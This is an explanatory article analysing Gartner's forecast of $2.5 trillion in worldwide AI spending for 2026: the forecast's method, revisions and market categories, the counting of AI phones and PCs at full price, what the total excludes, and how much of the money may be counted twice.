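# Gartner's forecast of $2.5 trillion in worldwide AI spending in 2026

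## What did Gartner forecast in January 2026, and how is the forecast made?

Gartner's AI spending forecast estimates how much the world spends on artificial intelligence in a year. Gartner, a research and advisory company in Stamford, Connecticut, adds up the sales of everything it classes as AI, from chips and servers to smartphones, software and consulting. It updates the figure quarterly. On 15 January 2026, Gartner (2026) put the total for 2026 at $2.528 trillion, 43.9% above its estimate of $1.757 trillion for 2025. It projected a further rise of 32% for 2027, to $3.337 trillion. In its text, Gartner shortens the 2026 figures to $2.52 trillion and 44%.

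AI infrastructure, the largest category in the forecast, accounts for slightly more than half of the extra $771 billion in 2026. It includes data center equipment as well as phones and PCs with AI features. Spending on AI-optimized servers, which use graphics processors or other chips designed to train and run AI models, rises 49% and makes up 17% of total AI spending. Gartner attributes the growth in infrastructure to technology companies building capacity ahead of demand. The biggest are the hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, which run data centers on the largest scale. They are followed by the neoclouds, newer and smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI computing.

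Gartner also has an older forecast series that covers all spending on information technology (IT). In February 2026 Gartner (2026) expected that total to reach $6.15 trillion for the year, up 10.8%. The AI figure is about 41% as large, but this is only a rough comparison of size because the AI total does not fit wholly inside the IT total. The AI total includes sales of chips to companies that build them into servers, while none of the IT forecast's five lines (data center systems, devices, software, IT services and communications services) is for chips. *Gartner Takes Another Stab At Forecasting AI Spending*, an article in the data center trade publication The Next Platform, used a slightly earlier IT forecast, got 41.5%, and described it as AI's share of IT spending, which treats the AI total as if it were entirely part of the IT total.

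### The firm behind the number

Gartner sells advice, mostly by subscription. According to its *2025 Annual Report*, Gartner took in $6.5 billion that year. About $5.1 billion came from the division that sells research and conversations with analysts, $645 million from conferences and $552 million from consulting. More than 13,000 enterprises subscribe.

Those clients include both buyers and sellers in the market that the forecast measures. Gartner helps chief information officers and finance chiefs choose AI tools and decide what to pay for. It also advises the companies that sell the tools on which products to back and how to price them. In its letter to shareholders for 2024, Gartner reported that technology vendors accounted for a little under one quarter of its contract value, which is roughly the annual value of its active subscriptions. Alongside a July 2026 forecast for AI platforms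 and models, Gartner (2026) advertised a product that projects each vendor's future market share. Suppliers use it to compare themselves with competitors.

So the firm has an interest in AI looking large and hard to navigate, especially because the rest of its business has hardly been growing. Contract value rose 1% in 2025, held back mainly by cuts in the US federal government, and the number of subscribing enterprises fell from 15,200 in 2022 to 13,300. In the second quarter of 2026, Gartner (2026) reported contract value up 1.7% on the year and revenue slightly down. Its management told shareholders in the annual report that AI "creates a long-term growth runway". BTW Media, in a profile of Gartner's chief forecaster, likewise says that a fast-moving AI market creates demand for forecasts, advisory calls and conferences, and that Gartner's authority is one of its commercial assets.

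This does not show that the figure is too high. Most of Gartner's contract value comes from clients other than technology vendors, and a chief information officer who overspends because of an inflated forecast has a reason not to renew. Gartner also publishes findings that vendors would rather not see. Its January announcement places AI in the "Trough of Disillusionment" throughout 2026, Gartner's term for the stage at which a technology disappoints the people who expected most from it. In September 2026, Gartner warned clients that write-downs of AI assets could exceed $4 trillion by 2032, according to Software Strategies Blog. Gartner also claims "independence and objectivity" in its announcements, but the phrase is part of a standard marketing paragraph and is weak evidence of either. A better safeguard is that many of the companies whose sales Gartner estimates are publicly listed and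 publish accounts, so anyone can later compare parts of the forecast with those companies' actual sales.

Nearly every explanation of the forecast that reaches the press comes from John-David Lovelock. The Economic Times called him Gartner's chief forecaster in April 2026, according to BTW Media, and a November 2026 Gartner release gives his title as Distinguished VP Analyst, Chief of Research. He does not produce the numbers alone. Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner's $5.95 trillion AI forecast* (2026) lists ten authors for the edition that clients received in July 2026, and Lovelock is not one of them. BTW Media describes him as a leading interpreter of a larger institutional process, which seems about right.

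### From vendors' sales to a world total

The January announcement does not explain how Gartner made the forecast, but an IT forecast that the firm published less than three weeks later includes a paragraph on its method. Gartner says there that it relies heavily on "rigorous analysis of the sales by over a thousand vendors". It supplements its own research with information others have published, and uses both to build the database of market sizes on which it bases the IT forecast. Gartner (2025) included almost the same paragraph in a narrower forerunner of the AI forecast, published in March 2025, which put spending on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) at $644 billion for 2025. The January forecast of total AI spending presumably uses the same database and the same kind of research.

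Gartner's analysts start by estimating what vendors recently sold in each market. They then project each market forward using separate assumptions and add the markets together. The underlying data can be detailed. For example, Gartner's June 2026 forecast of AI platforms and models, a small part of total AI spending, included a country-level dataset of 1,316 rows covering nine regions and seven years, according to Software Strategies Blog.

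Some of the assumptions behind the January figure are public at second hand. Gartner's clients received the full version on 17 December 2025, and Software Strategies Blog's *Data readiness and security are driving AI’s $4.7 trillion run* (2025) summarizes it market by market. A few examples give the flavor:

- In infrastructure, Gartner assumes that export restrictions hold average selling prices in China at about half the North American level through 2029.
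- In devices, it assumes that more than 99% of PC processors will have built-in AI functions by 2029, up from 15% in 2024.
- In services, it expects companies to abandon 35% of their trial AI projects in 2029, against 60% in 2024.
- In software, it has spending on products without agentic features (the ability to carry out tasks in several steps) starting to fall in 2027.

The Chinese price level is a judgment about trade policy, and the abandonment rate is a judgment about how well companies will learn to use the technology. The assumption about PC processors is closer to a matter of classification. Once nearly every new PC has a chip with AI functions, nearly all spending on new PCs can count as AI spending, whether or not buyers wanted the feature. When Lovelock presented the 2025 forecast for generative AI, he said that consumers were not chasing AI features but would have to buy them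 because manufacturers were making them standard.

Gartner's forecast adds up the money that sellers take in. In an interview for The Next Platform's *Dicing, Slicing, And Augmenting Gartner’s AI Spending Forecast* (2025), Lovelock was asked what the line for AI chips meant. "This is a spending forecast, not a value-add projection," he replied, explaining that it represents what semiconductor companies will make in a year and what companies selling servers will make in a year. Value added is a company's sales minus the cost of the inputs it bought, and economists sum it to count each dollar of output once. A sum of sales can count the same output more than once, so it can exceed the value of the finished goods.

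The same principle excludes some activity. One of Gartner's markets is AI-optimized infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which is AI computing capacity that customers rent from a cloud company. Lovelock told The Next Platform that this category includes only the revenue hyperscalers book from such rentals. When Microsoft runs its Copilot assistant on its own servers, no one pays rent, so Gartner counts nothing under IaaS and counts what customers pay for Copilot under software. Gartner does not try to track what a company's computing would have cost if one department had charged another for it.

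### A forecast that comes out every quarter

Gartner names each edition of the forecast by quarter, and the January figure comes from the edition for the fourth quarter of 2025 (4Q25). Clients first get a detailed version with a workbook, projections for several years (to 2029 in the 4Q25 edition) and a breakdown of each market into smaller ones. Gartner publishes a press release with a short table some weeks later. The gap was four weeks for 4Q25 and five for the edition that clients received on 7 October 2026.

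The headline growth rate depends on Gartner's 2025 figure of $1.757 trillion, which is an estimate. Gartner completed the 4Q25 edition in December, with two weeks of the year left and before most companies had reported their sales for the last quarter. In September 2025, Gartner (2025) had put the year's spending at $1.478 trillion. Gartner (2026) raised the figure to $1.765 trillion in May 2026, and later editions have raised it again.

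| Edition | Date | Estimate of AI spending in 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2Q25 | 17 September 2025 (public) | $1.478 trillion | Gartner |
| 4Q25 | 17 December 2025 (clients), 15 January 2026 (public) | $1.757 trillion | Gartner |
| 1Q26 | 19 May 2026 (public) | $1.765 trillion | Gartner |
| 2Q26 | 24 July 2026 (clients) | about $1.79 trillion | Software Strategies Blog |
| 3Q26 | 7 October 2026 (clients) | $1.80 trillion | Software Strategies Blog |

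The first step, at 19%, is by far the largest, and new sales data probably explain only part of it. Between the same two editions, Gartner also raised its figure for 2024 by 16%, from $988 billion to $1.144 trillion, although that year's sales were already largely known. The January table also adds lines for AI cybersecurity and AI data, and its figure for AI services in 2025 is $439 billion, up from $283 billion in the September table. These changes suggest that Gartner widened its definition of AI spending, though it did not explain the change in either announcement. Comparing the September and January forecasts as if they measured the same thing will overstate how much Gartner's view of the market had changed.

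The revisions since January have been small, about 2% in all, but they affect the growth rate. Spending of $2.528 trillion in 2026 would be a rise of about 40% from the latest estimate for 2025, rather than the 44% in the announcement.

### What outsiders cannot check

Gartner's model is proprietary. According to BTW Media, Gartner does not disclose how much weight each vendor's sales carry, its rules for revising earlier figures, or its full treatment of exchange rates, price changes and stock that distributors have bought but not yet sold. It also does not disclose how it corrects for vendors who would like their market to look bigger. This is a concern because the method begins with vendors' sales, and a software company that wants to appear successful in AI has an incentive to label as much of its revenue as it can as AI.

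Gartner's public tables also give no margin of error. The January table lists total spending for 2026 as $2,527,845 million, but a reader cannot tell whether Gartner's analysts would be surprised if the outcome differed by 5% or only if it differed by 25%. The total has seven digits because it is the sum of many smaller estimates, so its precision is not evidence of accuracy.

The short public version makes the forecast even harder to check. In September 2025 Gartner published separate figures for servers, chips, rented computing, PCs and smartphones, and outsiders could compare each one with the accounts of the companies that dominate that market. In January it included them all in a single figure for AI infrastructure. The Next Platform complained that it could no longer separate data center equipment from PCs, tablets and phones.

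Gartner openly states one important assumption. "The forecast assumes continued investment in AI infrastructure expansion," Lovelock said of the September 2025 edition, as the major hyperscalers spend more on data centers. The January announcement includes the same assumption, describing technology providers that "continue to build out AI foundations". This was reasonable for 2026, because the largest buyers had already made many of their plans for the year. But if a few hyperscalers decided to halve their orders, the total would fall a long way, and Gartner's published figures do not show how far. The forecast also cannot serve as independent evidence that the building boom will last, because Gartner assumed it would.

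### Spending, investment, revenue and capital spending

People who discuss the forecast often use these four words interchangeably. Lovelock himself refers to hyperscalers' "investments in data centers" when he means their capital spending, which is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. An invented example shows how the words' meanings differ.

Suppose a neocloud raises $120 million from shareholders and lenders. It puts up a building for $20 million, buys AI-optimized servers for $100 million, and rents the servers to a software company for $30 million in the first year.

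The $120 million that the neocloud raised is investment in the narrow sense, money put into a business in the hope of a return. Gartner does not count it in its total because raising money is not a sale of AI; Lovelock mentions venture capital only as something that supports AI spending. The neocloud's capital spending on the building and servers is also $120 million. Its revenue is $30 million, and the server maker's is $100 million.

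Gartner would count $130 million as AI spending, made up of $100 million for the servers and $30 million for the rented computing. It would exclude the building because none of its categories covers construction. If a hyperscaler had bought the same servers to run its own AI assistant, Gartner would not count the $30 million in rent, but would count whatever customers paid for the assistant as software.

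## What is counted in the $2.5 trillion?

Gartner divides AI spending into eight markets. Infrastructure, services and software make up 95% of the 2026 total, and the other five markets account for the remaining $120 billion. The amounts in this table come from Gartner's January announcement, and the growth rates and shares are calculated from those amounts.

| Market | 2025 ($ billion) | 2026 ($ billion) | Growth | Share of 2026 total |
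|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure | 965.0 | 1,366.4 | 42% | 54.1% |
| AI services | 439.4 | 588.6 | 34% | 23.3% |
| AI software | 283.1 | 452.5 | 60% | 17.9% |
| AI cybersecurity | 25.9 | 51.3 | 98% | 2.0% |
| AI platforms for data science and machine learning | 21.9 | 31.1 | 42% | 1.2% |
| AI models | 14.4 | 26.4 | 83% | 1.0% |
| AI application development platforms | 6.6 | 8.4 | 28% | 0.3% |
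| AI data | 0.8 | 3.1 | 277% | 0.1% |
| Total | 1,757.2 | 2,527.8 | 44% | 100% |

Gartner expects AI models, such as those behind chatbots, to make up only 1% of the total in 2026. It expects buyers to spend about $52 on infrastructure for every dollar spent on models.

### AI infrastructure

When Gartner announced the next edition of the forecast in May 2026, Lovelock said this market consisted of AI-optimized servers, AI network fabric, AI processing semiconductors, AI-optimized IaaS and devices.

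AI-optimized servers are racks of machines for data centers. According to Software Strategies Blog, Gartner expected Nvidia's NVL72, a cabinet that links 72 graphics processors, to become the standard choice for large clusters by 2026. Network fabric is the equipment that connects servers so that thousands of chips can work on one job. AI processing semiconductors are the chips themselves, and since many of them end up inside the servers, the two categories overlap. AI-optimized IaaS is rented computing, and devices are phones and PCs that can run AI models on their own processors.

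The January announcement gives the size of only one of these parts, AI-optimized servers, which make up 17% of all AI spending, or about $430 billion (between $417 billion and $442 billion, because Gartner rounded the percentage). For the other parts, the best public guide is the more detailed table that Gartner published in September 2025, when its total for 2026 was lower, at $2.02 trillion.

| Part of infrastructure (September 2025 forecast) | 2025 ($ billion) | 2026 ($ billion) | Growth |
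|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI smartphones | 298.2 | 393.3 | 32% |
| AI-optimized servers | 267.5 | 329.5 | 23% |
| AI processing semiconductors | 209.2 | 267.9 | 28% |
| AI PCs | 90.4 | 144.4 | 60% |
| AI-optimized IaaS | 18.3 | 37.5 | 105% |
| Sum of the five | 883.7 | 1,172.7 | 33% |

Smartphones were the largest item. Phones and PCs together came to $538 billion, which is 46% of the sum and far more than Gartner then expected buyers to spend on servers. So a large part of what Gartner now calls AI infrastructure is phones and PCs.

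The five lines add up to $194 billion less than January's infrastructure figure. About $100 billion of the gap comes from a higher forecast for servers. Some of the rest is probably network fabric, which had no line of its own in September, and Gartner may also have raised its figures for chips, rentals or devices.

Devices probably still accounted for more spending than servers in the January forecast. Lovelock said in May that server spending would triple over five years "to become the largest subsegment", which implies that another subsegment was still larger, and devices are the only likely candidate. By November 2026, Gartner had raised its forecast of server spending in 2026 to $528 billion and called servers the largest segment of infrastructure.

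### Phones and PCs

In September 2025, Gartner (2025) defined a GenAI smartphone as one with a built-in neural processing unit (NPU), or similar circuitry, that can run small language models. An NPU is the part of a phone's or PC's processor that handles AI calculations. The category includes premium phones and basic ones costing less than $350. It excludes the simplest phones, which Gartner calls utility smartphones and does not expect to ever have NPUs.

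Gartner expected manufacturers to sell 559 million GenAI smartphones in 2026 for $393 billion, or about $704 each. That is the price of a whole phone, so Gartner evidently counts the full price, including the screen, camera and battery. The average price was about $940 in 2024 and $807 in 2025, and it is falling because NPUs are spreading from expensive phones to cheaper ones.

Suppose, for example, that a manufacturer sells 10 million phones in 2025 at $300 each, and the model has no NPU. Gartner would count none of that $3 billion as AI spending. In 2026 the manufacturer adds an NPU to the new version, keeps the price at $300 and again sells 10 million. Gartner's figure for AI spending would rise by $3 billion, although people spent the same amount on phones in both years. The full price of each phone would count, whether the buyer wanted to run a language model on it or chose it for the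 camera.

Something similar is happening to PCs. In August 2025 Gartner (2025) forecast that manufacturers would ship 77.8 million AI PCs that year, 31% of the market, and that the share would reach 55% in 2026. heise online's *Market researchers*, a German news report on the forecast, gives the 2026 figure as 143 million machines. These figures imply total PC shipments of about 250 million in 2025 and 260 million in 2026. AI PC shipments would therefore rise by 65 million while total shipments rose by only about 10 million, so most of the additional AI PCs would take the place of PCs without an NPU.

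In October 2025 Gartner (2025) expected spending on devices of all kinds to rise by $53 billion in 2026, from $783 billion to $836 billion. A month earlier, it had forecast that spending on AI phones and PCs would rise by $149 billion. If both forecasts were right, spending on all other devices would fall by $96 billion. Nearly two-thirds of the growth in spending on AI devices would then come from AI models replacing ordinary ones, without adding to total spending on devices. That $96 billion is almost a fifth of the total growth in AI spending that Gartner forecast in September for 2026.

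Prickett Morgan (2025), in *Picking Apart An Ebullient GenAI Spending Forecast*, wrote that companies were putting AI functions into PCs "that most consumers do not actively want". Gartner's own analyst Lovelock made much the same point about consumers, and Gartner (2024) predicted that by 2026 AI laptops would be the only kind available to large businesses. Gartner analyst Ranjit Atwal saw some deliberate demand, saying in August 2025 that users would invest in AI PCs to prepare for what was coming. But in September he said that most people still did everything on their smartphones by text or touch.

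Counting the full price is defensible because nobody can buy the NPU separately, and a company that writes AI applications for phones needs to know how many phones can run them. But the total is misleading if readers take it as a measure of how much people are willing to pay for AI.

When Prickett Morgan removed devices from Gartner's March 2025 forecast for generative AI, spending in 2025 fell from $644 billion to $245.5 billion, and growth for the year fell from 76% to 48.5%. Removing devices changes the January 2026 forecast less. If Gartner kept its September figures for phones and PCs, the total without them is about $1.99 trillion, a fifth lower, but it grows by 45%, slightly faster than the total with them.

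AI devices will also add less growth later on. Once every new phone and PC has an NPU, spending on AI devices can grow only as fast as spending on devices overall. Gartner expects all premium smartphones to have generative AI features by 2029 and says AI PCs will be the norm by then. It has overestimated the pace before. In 2024 it forecast that AI PCs would make up 43% of shipments in 2025, but a year later it cut that to 31%, which Atwal attributed to tariffs and to buyers holding off in an uncertain market. The Next Platform considers AI devices worth tracking as a category only for a short time, since eventually all personal devices will be AI devices.

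### Software with AI built in

Most of what Gartner calls AI software is also embedded AI, meaning AI features in products people buy for other reasons. Lovelock said in January that in 2026 companies would mostly get AI from their "incumbent software provider", the firm whose products they already use. A typical buyer gets a familiar accounting or customer-management program with an AI assistant added.

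In the client edition behind the January figure, Gartner forecast $264.75 billion for chatbots and $371.40 billion for agentic AI in 2027, according to Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner 4Q25*. Together these make $636.15 billion, the whole AI software line for 2027 in the January table. Very little of this is for agents that companies buy separately. In the July 2026 edition, Software Strategies Blog found only $347 million in 2026 for agents that work across several vendors' software.

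For products other than phones, it is less clear how much of the price Gartner counts. The Next Platform wrote in January that as products gain AI functions "they get counted in the AI bucket", even if the functions are minor. Gartner has not said in its announcements whether it counts the full price or a fraction. One of its assumptions suggests the full price: that software with agentic features will pass 50% of all spending on application software by the end of 2028, up from 2% in 2024. This is plausible if whole products count, because vendors can add an agent to most of what they sell within a few years, but much less plausible if only the agents count, because companies would have to pay as much for them as for everything else in their software.

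A second invented example shows how much the difference matters. A company with 2,000 employees pays $500 a year per person for office software, or $1 million in all. The vendor adds an AI assistant and raises the price by 5%. The company renews, perhaps because switching products would be a nuisance, and now pays $1.05 million. If Gartner counts the full price, AI spending rises by $1.05 million. If it counts only the increase, AI spending rises by $50,000. Even the smaller amount may not reflect a choice to buy AI if the vendor offers no version without the assistant.

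In February 2026, Gartner forecast that total software spending would rise by $184 billion in 2026, to $1.434 trillion. In the January table, spending on AI software rises by $169 billion. If the $184 billion includes all of the $169 billion, as it presumably does, spending on software without AI grows by only about 1.5%. Some of the growth in AI software must be companies paying more for features they find useful, and some must be existing products that have changed category, but it is impossible to tell from Gartner's public figures how much is due to each.

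Vendors also have their own reasons to add the features. Gibson (2026), in *AI spend soars to unprecedented levels*, reports Gartner's view that software vendors are quickly building agents into existing products to stay relevant and to defend against agents that work across many programs. The same article says that companies do use the simpler features to automate workflows and make decisions, so the spending is not all relabeling. But it would probably rise even if customers were indifferent, because vendors decide what goes into the next version.

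### Services and the smaller markets

The $589 billion for AI services pays mostly for people's work. Lovelock said in November 2026 that the firms in this market help organizations with strategy, data preparation, integration and keeping AI systems running.

Gartner divides the AI services market into direct services, which are AI projects led by consultants, and indirect services. Lovelock, quoted by Gibson, describes indirect services as smaller projects that help companies use the AI features of software they already have. According to Software Strategies Blog, Gartner expected in its July 2026 edition that indirect services would grow by 34.5% a year through 2030, more than twice as fast as direct services, and overtake them in 2028. Embedded AI therefore adds to this market too. For example, when a vendor adds an assistant to its accounting program, a consultant's work setting it up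 can count as an AI service.

The other five markets are small. Two of them also depend on what vendors add to existing products or on work companies did before generative AI.

- AI cybersecurity ($51 billion) is mainly security software with AI features. Protecting AI systems themselves accounted for only $1.5 billion of the $25.9 billion that Gartner counted for 2025, according to Software Strategies Blog.
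- Platforms for data science and machine learning ($31 billion) are the tools with which a company's own specialists build, train and run models. They include older kinds of AI, such as models that predict which customers will leave.
- AI models ($26 billion) covers payments for the use of generative models. When Gartner gave a breakdown in July 2026, general-purpose models made up $23.4 billion of a slightly higher total and models for particular industries or tasks made up $4.9 billion.
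- Application development platforms ($8 billion) are for building custom AI applications. The customers include software vendors and consulting firms as well as companies that want an application for themselves.
- AI data ($3 billion) has four parts: artificially generated training data, software that combines data from different systems, tools for controlling how a company uses its data, and ready-made datasets such as libraries of labeled images. Its growth of 277% looks dramatic because the market was worth just $134 million in 2024.

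Gartner's figure for AI models may leave out some of what customers pay for them. The Next Platform thought in September 2025 that Gartner was counting some payments for access to generative models under services, together with consulting and technical support. Gartner has not published enough detail to settle this, so it is hard to compare the figure with model developers' revenue.

### What Gartner leaves out

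As the Copilot example showed, Gartner does not count a cloud company's use of its own servers. Lovelock gave The Next Platform a second example, Google, which runs its Gemini models on its own machines and offers the models to businesses and consumers. Gartner counts the equipment when Google buys it and what customers pay for Gemini, but not the computing Google does to run the models.

Lovelock said that hyperscalers were building their largest data centers to sell their own AI products and services rather than to rent out the capacity. This helps explain why Gartner's September table listed only $37.5 billion for rented AI computing in 2026, about a ninth of the amount for servers.

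Sometimes the customer pays nothing for the AI either. Prickett Morgan points out that a lot of machine learning runs search engines and recommendation systems. If Meta buys servers to choose which posts and advertisements people see, Gartner counts the servers. Advertisers may then spend more with Meta because the system works better, but Gartner's total leaves out that revenue because none of the eight markets is for advertising.

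The total also appears to exclude buildings, land, electricity and companies' own staff. Gartner's announcements do not state this, but its list of what infrastructure contains includes none of these items, and none of them obviously belongs in any of the eight markets. Construction firms, landowners and power companies are unlikely to be among the vendors whose sales Gartner adds up.

Some of these costs still enter the total indirectly, through prices. A neocloud's rent has to cover its electricity, and a consulting firm's fees have to cover its consultants' pay. Similar work can therefore count differently. If a bank hires a consulting firm to build a fraud detection system, the fee counts as AI spending, but the salaries of the bank's own engineers would not count if they built the same system.

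Gartner's total includes the machines in AI data centers but not the buildings. This is easy to overlook because Gartner talks about data centers so much. In Gibson's article, for example, Lovelock calls the construction of AI data center capacity the largest infrastructure project in human history. The trade publication Channel Dive, reporting on the January forecast, wrote that investment in data centers, servers and other hardware had reached nearly $1.8 trillion in 2025, but that was Gartner's figure for all eight markets. Infrastructure was $965 billion, and if the September figures still held, about $389 billion of that was phones and PCs.

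The January total also left out some AI products that consumers pay for. Gartner added consumer agents and assistants to the forecast only in the July 2026 edition, so the January total apparently excludes consumer subscriptions to chatbots such as ChatGPT, although it includes the full price of phones whose owners might never use their AI features. The addition raised Gartner's forecast for 2030 by $133 billion, according to Software Strategies Blog.

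## Is the same money counted more than once?

Yes, some of the money is counted more than once, though probably no more than about 15% of the total. When one seller in Gartner's total supplies another, the price of the first sale becomes part of the price of the second, so the same dollars can enter the total twice, most clearly in the case of AI chips.

### One chip, four sales

The prices in this example are invented. A chip company sells an AI chip to a server maker for $30,000. The server maker buys $6,000 of other parts, builds a server around the chip and sells it to a cloud company for $40,000. In the first year, the cloud company spends $1,000 on electricity and rents the server to a software company for $12,000. The software company runs an AI assistant on it, and households pay $20,000 for the assistant that year.

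| Seller | Sales | Inputs bought | Value added | Sales in Gartner's markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip company | $30,000 | $0 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Suppliers of other parts | $6,000 | $0 | $6,000 | $0 |
| Server maker | $40,000 | $36,000 | $4,000 | $40,000 |
| Power company | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Cloud company | $12,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 | $12,000 |
| Software company | $20,000 | $12,000 | $8,000 | $20,000 |
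| Total | $109,000 | $49,000 | $60,000 | $102,000 |

Value added totals $60,000, which equals the combined price of the two finished products, the server at $40,000 and the assistant at $20,000. If Gartner adds its markets together without adjusting them, it gets $102,000. The extra $42,000 is the price of the chip, which is already included in the price of the server, plus the rent, which the software company has to recover from its customers.

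The server isn't one of the cloud company's inputs, because it will last for years. Economists treat it as an investment and count it as a finished product, like a new factory. By that standard, Gartner counts nothing twice when it includes both the servers Microsoft buys and its sales of Copilot, which runs on them. A measure of only what final customers pay for AI would have to leave out the servers, since those customers' payments have to cover the cost of the servers over time.

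### Do the chip and server figures overlap?

Gartner does not explain in its announcements whether the figure for servers includes chips already counted in the figure for chips, and two outside readers have reached opposite conclusions.

The Next Platform concluded that Gartner cannot have counted the same processors twice, since it adds all the lines together. The outlet had guessed that the chip line might include processors that hyperscalers order directly from chip designers for their own machines, and had asked Lovelock about this in September 2025. He replied that the forecast showed what chip and server companies each take in and was "not a value-add projection".

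That assumes Gartner would not add overlapping figures, which is the point in dispute. Lovelock's reply fits better with the view that it did. Semiconductor companies' annual revenue includes the chips they sell to server makers, and server makers' revenue includes the price of those chips. A value-added measure would have removed this double counting, but he said the forecast was not one.

Louis Columbus, who writes Software Strategies Blog, read the July 2026 client edition of the forecast. He reports that, according to a note in it, the forecast covers every stage of the AI value chain, so a chip counts once on its own and again as part of a server. He advises readers to treat the total as the size of the AI economy, not as the budgets of end users. The chip example may be his own gloss on a vaguer note, and the July edition came two editions after the one behind the January figure. But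 his account is based on Gartner's own document, which is more direct evidence than the short reply that The Next Platform was interpreting.

Other Gartner figures support Columbus. *Forecast Analysis* (O'Connell, 2025), a Gartner study of AI-optimized servers, forecasts $461 billion of "end-user spending" in 2029, after growth of 26.9% a year from 2024. That implies $140 billion in 2024, which matches the server figure for that year in the September 2025 table of AI spending. So the server line seems to measure what buyers pay for complete machines. The forecast also implies a price of about $125,000 per server, which would be hard to explain if it excluded the chips.

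The chip line also matches another Gartner estimate. In January 2026, Gartner (2026) estimated from chip makers' sales that revenue from AI processing semiconductors had exceeded $200 billion in 2025. The September table lists $209 billion for that year. If Gartner had taken out the chips that go into servers, the table's figure should be much smaller. The overlap therefore looks real, though its size is uncertain.

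### Chips that may count only once

The Next Platform may still be right about part of the market, because some hyperscalers design their own AI chips. The research firm Dell'Oro Group named Google's tensor processing units and Amazon's Trainium chips, along with Nvidia's processors, as the main drivers of data center investment, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. In April 2026, Gartner (2026) also expected hyperscalers to increase demand for both graphics processors and custom chips.

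A hyperscaler that orders custom chips may pay the chip supplier directly and then pay a manufacturer only to build servers around them. Gartner would count the chips twice if it values the finished servers, but only once if it uses the manufacturer's bill. The server line in Gartner's September 2025 table covers servers with custom chips as well as those with graphics processors, but Gartner does not say how it values them.

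For 2024, the same table lists $138.8 billion for chips and $140.1 billion for servers. If all the chips had gone into those servers, only 1% of the servers' price would have been left for memory, casings, assembly and profit. Many of the chips must have gone elsewhere, perhaps straight to hyperscalers or into stock for servers that manufacturers would sell in 2025.

Some of the chips may have gone into PCs and phones. In May 2024, Gartner (2024) forecast $71 billion of AI chip revenue for that year, of which only $21 billion was for accelerators in servers. Gartner has changed its estimates a great deal since then, and possibly its definition too. Chips in PCs and phones would overlap with a different part of the AI spending total, because Gartner also counts the devices, apparently at full price.

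### An upper limit

Gartner's September 2025 table is detailed enough to calculate an upper limit on double counting for 2026. The limit assumes that every chip ends up in a server, phone or PC that Gartner also counts that year, and that every dollar spent on rented computing comes from a company whose own AI products are in the total. In that case, all the spending on chips ($267.9 billion) and rented computing ($37.5 billion) would be counted twice. Together they total $305 billion, or 15% of the $2.023 trillion that Gartner forecast at the time.

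The true figure is probably lower, partly because hyperscalers buy some chips directly. A chip sold in December 2026 may go into a server sold in 2027, in which case the 2026 total includes it only once. Some companies also rent AI computing without selling AI. A bank might rent servers to detect fraud, and since Gartner does not count the bank's loan income, the rent appears only once.

Gartner's July 2026 client edition forecasts $656 billion of chip sales and $982 billion of server sales in 2030, according to Software Strategies Blog, so chip sales equal about two-thirds of server sales. If chips made up two-thirds of the price of the servers in the September table, those servers would contain about $220 billion of chips in 2026, or 11% of that table's total. This estimate is rough because not all chips go into servers.

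The 15% ceiling leaves out some smaller overlaps. For example, a software vendor may pay to use an AI model and build it into a product, and Gartner may count both the model and the product. Adding all $26 billion of spending on models would raise the ceiling to 16%.

Since January the public tables have combined chips with the rest of infrastructure, so calculating an upper limit for later editions requires another assumption. Gartner put servers at $527.6 billion in November 2026, and EconoTimes' *Gartner Forecasts Global AI Spending Will Reach $4.05 Trillion in 2027* (2026) gives infrastructure as $1.563 trillion. If spending on AI phones and PCs stayed at the $538 billion in the September table, subtracting that and servers from infrastructure leaves about $497 billion for chips, rented computing and network equipment.

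| Edition | Year | Most that could overlap ($ billion) | Total AI spending ($ billion) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 2026 | 305 | 2,023 | 15% |
| January 2026 | 2026 | about 400 | 2,528 | 16% |
| November 2026 | 2026 | about 500 | 2,746 | 18% |
| July 2026 | 2030 | about 830 | 5,950 | 14% |

The January and November rows are too high by the amount spent on network equipment, a figure Gartner has not published. Higher memory prices have probably also pushed spending on AI phones and PCs above what Gartner expected in September 2025, which would add to the excess in both rows. The last row combines the July figure for chips with Gartner's October forecast of $174 billion for rented computing.

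The overlap would be larger if Gartner counted every kind of chip separately. In August, Gartner (2026) forecast $1.6 trillion of semiconductor revenue for 2026, with 36.5%, or about $580 billion, from AI data centers. That appears to be more than the November figures could include. The AI spending total presumably counts only processors separately and includes memory chips once, as part of the servers.

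Double counting hardly affects the growth rate. In the September table, total AI spending rises by 36.8% in 2026, or by 37.3% without chips and rented computing.

### Two Gartner figures for infrastructure in 2026

In October 2026, Gartner analyst Will Sommer said AI providers would spend nearly $1 trillion on AI infrastructure that year (Gibson, 2026, *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment*). A month later, Gartner's forecast for AI infrastructure spending that year was $1.563 trillion.

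The two figures measure different things. Sommer's refers to capital spending and comes from a study of possible write-downs. *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026) reports that the study forecasts $7.5 trillion in AI capital spending from 2025 through 2030. Sommer expected $6 trillion of that between 2027 and 2030, which leaves about $1.5 trillion for 2025 and 2026 together. This is consistent with nearly $1 trillion for 2026. The November figure covers all buyers, including people who buy a phone with AI features. It also includes rent for AI computing, which is a running cost for the customer.

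Subtracting those two items seems to close the gap:

| | 2026 ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| AI infrastructure, November 2026 | 1,563 |
| Less AI phones and PCs (September 2025 forecast) | −538 |
| Less rented AI computing (August 2026 forecast) | −42 |
| Remainder | 983 |

The figure for rented computing comes from Gartner (2026), which expected that market to grow by 96% in 2026.

The remainder is close to $1 trillion, but the match may be partly a coincidence. The $983 billion consists of $528 billion for servers and about $455 billion for chips and network equipment. If most of the chips are inside the servers, AI providers are paying a good deal less than $983 billion for equipment. Other companies also buy some of the servers. In January 2025, Gartner (2025) expected hyperscalers and IT services companies to account for over 70% of that year's spending on AI-optimized servers, which would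 leave less than 30% for other buyers.

Buildings, cooling and power equipment probably account for the difference. Companies normally include these in capital spending, while Gartner's AI infrastructure figure appears to leave them out. Gartner has not published a breakdown of Sommer's number, so readers cannot check how much these items add.

### Comparisons with GDP and IT spending

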